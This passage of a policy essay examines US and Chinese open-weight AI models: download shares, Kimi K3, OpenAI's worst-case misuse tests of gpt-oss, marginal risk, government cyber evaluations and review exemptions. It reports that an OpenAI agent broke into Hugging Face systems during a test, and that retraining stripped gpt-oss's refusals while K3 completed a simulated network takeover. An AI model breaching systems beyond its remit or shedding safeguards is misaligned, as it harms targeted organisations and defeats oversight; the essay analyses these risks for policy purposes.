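The fourth premise is the easiest to test because several groups measure adoption. Two studies covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* and *China wins the open model race* use downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on the same site.

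| What the study counts | American models | Chinese models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% | The Decoder |
| Downloads of popular new models (2025 study) | 27.9% | 44.2% | The Decoder |
| Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion | Lambert and Brand |

The shares in the first row are low partly because about half of Hugging Face's downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear country (Hugging Face, 2026).

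Downloads are a rough measure of adoption. Lambert and Brand count any request to the server that holds a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a hospital that copies a large model once and uses it daily adds one. They therefore also look at derivatives, the adapted versions that developers upload, and at use, measured by the tokens that the leading open models process on OpenRouter. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and their share of tokens reached 72.7% in January 2026. All three measures favour China, which makes its overall lead hard to dispute.

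gpt-oss is an exception to the trend. Its lead of more than twenty to one over Kimi K2 Thinking in first-month downloads is all the more striking because K2 Thinking scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI ran. On 23 May 2026 Lambert and Brand counted 68.3 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million for gpt-oss-120b. Among the models they track with more than 10 billion parameters, these were the two highest totals, ahead of every Qwen and DeepSeek model of that size. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same age.

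People were also still using gpt-oss-120b almost a year after its release. In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that it had 36% of the OpenRouter volume of Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer closed model from Anthropic. The size of gpt-oss-120b probably explains much of its popularity, since it needs only one processor. K2 Thinking was more capable than gpt-oss but far less popular, and it belongs to a class of models above 250 billion parameters, which need several processors. By contrast, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the popularity of Chinese open models mainly to their being the most capable.

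Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, and Lambert and Brand trace much of Alibaba's lead to small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI. Many of these models are too small for the work that a ministry would want from gpt-oss. National download totals therefore understate how well OpenAI did with mid-sized models, though they also reflect that it released nothing for the smallest devices.

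It is unclear whether gpt-oss took users from Chinese models. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before OpenAI's release, and their lead grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. The lead would presumably have grown faster without gpt-oss. But some gpt-oss users may have switched from Meta's Llama, which had fallen out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025, and those switches would not have taken users from Chinese models. The figures support a modest version of the fourth premise: one well-made American release can become the most popular model of its size, but gpt-oss did not stop the Chinese lead from growing.

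### Kimi K3 and an American legal model

In 2026 David Sacks reacted in two different ways to the same Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also outranked Opus 4.8 on text, and Axios put its cost about 40% lower. Mozilla reports more mixed results, mostly from developers' own tests. K3 roughly tied with Sol on computer-terminal tasks, at 88.3 to 88.8, but trailed Fable 5 by 81.2 to 86.6 on real software repairs and by a wide margin on professional office work. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, so few users can run the model themselves.

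On 17 July Sacks, who had given up his White House title but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called K3's results "concerning". He blamed American policy, including bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

On 21 August Sacks praised Tenet, a model from the American legal-technology startup Harvey. Harvey had built it with another American company, Fireworks AI, by training K3's weights further on legal data. Harvey said that Tenet set a record on a test of contract work and ran at less than a quarter of the cost of leading models. Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) reports that Sacks cited Tenet as proof that American companies "are building world-class specialized models". He argued that restrictions on open models would cripple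 startups like Harvey without stopping Chinese labs "from shipping the next Kimi".

The July reaction fits the standards argument only loosely. Sacks was alarmed that a Chinese company had come so close to the best closed American models, and he wrote before anyone could download K3. He would have had the same reason to worry if Moonshot had planned to keep the weights private.

The August reaction is harder to reconcile with the argument. The third premise is that a company that adopts a Chinese model favours Chinese interests. Tenet should then count as a small American defeat, because an American firm looked for the best base model it could get and chose Moonshot's, but Sacks counted it as an American success. If he was right, most of the benefit of an open model goes to whoever adapts it, and a French company that builds a good product on gpt-oss is mainly a success for France. The United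 States would then gain much less than OpenAI suggests from getting the world's developers to build on American models.

Sacks could answer that he was making the best of a situation he disliked. K3 exists, Americans are better off if they are free to use it, and he would no doubt have preferred Harvey to start from an American model. That answer is consistent, but it supports access to open models from any country and does not show that a country gains when others adopt its models.

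A better defence of the third premise is that companies depend on a model's developer for future versions. Harvey can keep its copy of K3 for good, but in a year or two it will want a stronger base model, and Moonshot may by then have closed its models or changed the terms. This dependence is real but fairly weak, because Harvey still has its legal data and can train another company's model on it. Customers of a closed service are worse off, since the supplier can withdraw the model altogether. Foreign companies that build on gpt-oss depend on OpenAI in the same limited way as Harvey depends on Moonshot.

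There are other cases like Harvey's. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in that period were Chinese models that they had fine-tuned, compressed or converted to run on particular hardware. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which can advertise their chips as well with a popular Chinese model as with an American one, published more new model repositories than anyone else. Hugging Face noted that they had optimised many of these models for their own processors.

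## The national-security case against publishing capable weights

Harvey could build its legal model because anyone can download Kimi K3 and retrain it. A criminal gang or a foreign army can do the same with K3 or gpt-oss. Security objections to open weights rest on three concerns. Criminals or terrorists may get dangerous help, especially with hacking or biological weapons. China may gain American know-how. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot then recall it.

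People in Washington had voiced all of these concerns before August 2025, but about open weights in general. Ben Brooks's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that members of both parties in Congress had repeatedly proposed allowing open release of frontier models only if they posed a low risk. President Biden's executive order on AI had listed the removal of safeguards as a danger of publishing weights. Semafor reported that unnamed officials in the Trump administration had raised the worry about know-how. Semafor also recalled that some policymakers had criticised Meta after reports that Chinese researchers had built military AI with its Llama models.

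Public objections to gpt-oss itself are hard to find. One reason may be that others shared the view Caleb Withers expressed two weeks before the release in *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the Action Plan by researchers at CNAS, a Washington security think tank. Withers wrote that the plan arguably left room for future limits on open weights, but that the priority for now should be catching up with Chinese open models, which were beating American ones.

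### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous attackers could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not train a comparable one from scratch.

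They measured the result against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology, but had judged o3 to be below that level. A model no more capable than o3 in biology could therefore be treated as below High.

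In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in, the model performed roughly as well as o3. Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity, where it stayed below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field.

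The tests confirmed the concern about safeguards. After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the training data, but o4-mini, which had no such cut, did about as well on the biology tests. gpt-oss was therefore fairly safe to publish because its abilities were limited, and its refusals offered little protection against a determined attacker.

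Outside reviewers checked part of this work and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2025) explains that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published what a model must do to count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the comparison with o3 much more easily than the claim that gpt-oss was below High.

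### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI also argued from marginal risk, as NTIA had in 2024. If an attacker can already download a model that is equally good at the dangerous task, withholding another one does not make anyone safer. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and they concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They did not retrain the Chinese models for misuse, so the true difference between those models and gpt-oss was probably even smaller.

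The baseline changes as new open models come out, and it changed during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger, by about 3 to 5 points on average. After Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. gpt-oss was no less capable than before, but the two Chinese releases had made it look safer to publish. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later models.

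If ten releases in a row each add three points on a test of dangerous ability, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the last model scores 30 points higher than the one before the series began. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

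Another gap is that nobody asked METR, in its review, to consider a well-funded biology company that retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the retrained model. OpenAI assessed the risk of its own model but cannot control what others build from it and release.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond those already available, is a sensible guide to a single release, since keeping gpt-oss private would not have removed Qwen3 from anyone's computer. Over a long series of releases, however, small additions can accumulate, and only an absolute limit can stop the total risk from rising. This makes OpenAI's refusal to publish its threshold more serious than it first appears.

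### What China could learn from American models

The concern about passing know-how to Chinese labs applies only weakly to gpt-oss. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Alibaba's Qwen3 already scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same. Labs could also learn little from the weights, which do not reveal OpenAI's training recipe. A Chinese lab could lawfully train its own model on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes out, but the leading labs had little reason to imitate a model they had already matched, though weaker labs may have gained more.

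By July 2026 the administration was accusing Chinese labs of taking know-how from closed models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Kratsios said the next day that Moonshot had built a sophisticated system to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. The technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

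Anthropic never published Fable's weights. If Kratsios was right, a Chinese company learned from a closed American model by using it as a customer would, but on a huge scale and in disguise. Keeping weights private makes copying harder but does not prevent this. Fedasiuk also thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its training method, and expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese labs but not halt them.

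### The security case for open weights

Some people in Washington see open weights as an asset to national security. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) calls open models a national security imperative. The most concrete argument is that soldiers, intelligence analysts and defence contractors, who often work on networks without internet access, can install gpt-oss there, adapt it to secret data and keep using it regardless of their relations with OpenAI.

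CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article of 13 November 2025, which reported that the military and its contractors were significantly interested in the models and wanted secure, offline systems they could customise. This is evidence of demand, but not of how many units came to depend on gpt-oss.

Closed models have since reached some of the same users. ExecutiveGov's *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (2026) reports an agreement to run OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's classified settings. OpenAI announced the deal after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its main AI portal for unclassified work, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A ship without a reliable connection still needs a model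 on board, and gpt-oss-20b would run on a laptop. Open weights also protect an agency from a supplier that withdraws or changes its model.

But OpenAI could meet the Pentagon's needs without publishing a model's weights, by giving them only to the armed forces under contract. The military case therefore supports giving agencies and contractors access to weights. It supports a public release only because publication is cheaper and lets small contractors experiment without permission.

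Brooks makes a broader case in AI Frontiers. He notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and that Meta had begun citing safety as a reason to withhold its own best models. He fears that companies are settling on a rule of releasing only models that trail the frontier, which would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few firms. He concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. But he argues that others, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA or repair software, share the work of preventing harm, and that governments should restrict general-purpose technology only on strong evidence.

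That is a reasonable standard, but part of his argument is now dated. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws.

### Kimi K3 and the shrinking gap

Kimi K3, an open model, made the worry about misuse much more concrete. In July 2026 the American CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested its hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on two main tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

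| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading closed models gained full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 never did. But K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

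A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed all five of OpenAI's simulated attacks. OpenAI used different networks, so the results are not strictly comparable, but it is clear enough that open models have improved at such attacks. A developer who cares only about marginal risk could call K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench a modest step, but an open model that can sometimes break into a network unaided is a large step from gpt-oss.

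*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI based the new estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, before it had tested K3 in the same way, and cautioned that open models might not repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at 4 to 8 months.

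Defenders who get the best closed models first can use this delay to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become free to download. But the delay is short for a hospital or a water company that replaces its software every few years, and the attacks are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

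### Would restricting Chinese models help?

K3 also revived efforts to keep Chinese open models out of the United States. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans. According to *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Сизов, 2026), Axios attributed the push to requests from American frontier labs, while Politico reported that the Commerce Department would not act soon.

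Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a commercial case against such models. He argued that the government should find a reason to create regulatory fear and doubt about them, because open weights were bound to hold back investment by frontier labs. He soon withdrew his claims that this was the White House's best strategy and that open models necessarily slow the technology down. Ball was posting on his own account, so his remarks do not establish company policy, but they are in tension with OpenAI's essay from the year before, which praised open models as a source of American influence.

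Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions, on 24 July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign that version. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot see. Many of the signatories build or sell services around open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

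An incident that same month supports them. During a test, an OpenAI agent running on a closed American model broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The same commentary argues that an American ban would not reduce the danger from hackers, since everyone outside the United States could still download the weights.

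That objection is strong because a model's country of origin hardly matters to a criminal. Barring Harvey from building on K3 in San Francisco would not make K3 less useful to a gang in Minsk, and a capable American model would be just as useful to the gang. A ban could address other risks, such as hidden flaws in models that run American infrastructure.

A developer's nationality matters most for the transfer of know-how. Chinese labs can study American work through the weights OpenAI publishes, and American companies gain from Moonshot's releases. Anyone who fears losing American know-how should therefore worry about American releases and welcome Chinese ones, which is nearly the opposite of the policy officials were discussing.

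Users can train the safeguards out of any open model, but American models may start with better ones, and the US government can ask an American company to test a model before releasing it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, the world would use Chinese models instead, which might be more dangerous.

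### The exemption for American open models

In August 2026 the White House declined to use that power over American open models. An executive order in June had directed national security agencies to create classified tests for models that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, with up to 30 days for testing before a wider release. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the details of the tests were final, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

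The next day officials explained the scheme to AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that officials would ask only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them, and that American open-weight models were exempt. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

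On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI competitive and "make it the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He was on stage with Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI, an American company that had signed the July letter. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that Cairncross opposed traditional regulation, saying it would be out of date within 48 hours.

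The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release is the last chance to act on a danger in an open model. Even Brooks, who wanted open models at the frontier, would have accepted outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with CAISI.

The exemption probably had little immediate downside, because the most capable open models were Chinese and already outside the scheme. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that exempt models might still face review after a breakthrough. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

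That change would help less than it seems to. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so an American open model could match the hacking ability that caused alarm in April 2026 and still be behind the frontier at release, where a test that applies only to frontier models would miss it. The scheme needs a fixed threshold for dangerous ability, for the same reason that marginal risk needs an absolute limit.

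On 24 September Hedlin proposed another way for Washington to gain some influence over open models. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, and would pay only when they delivered open models that met set standards of performance and safety. This would give developers a strong reason to submit to testing. But the safety standard would have to include safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and AISI warns that no current approach guarantees safety in an open model.
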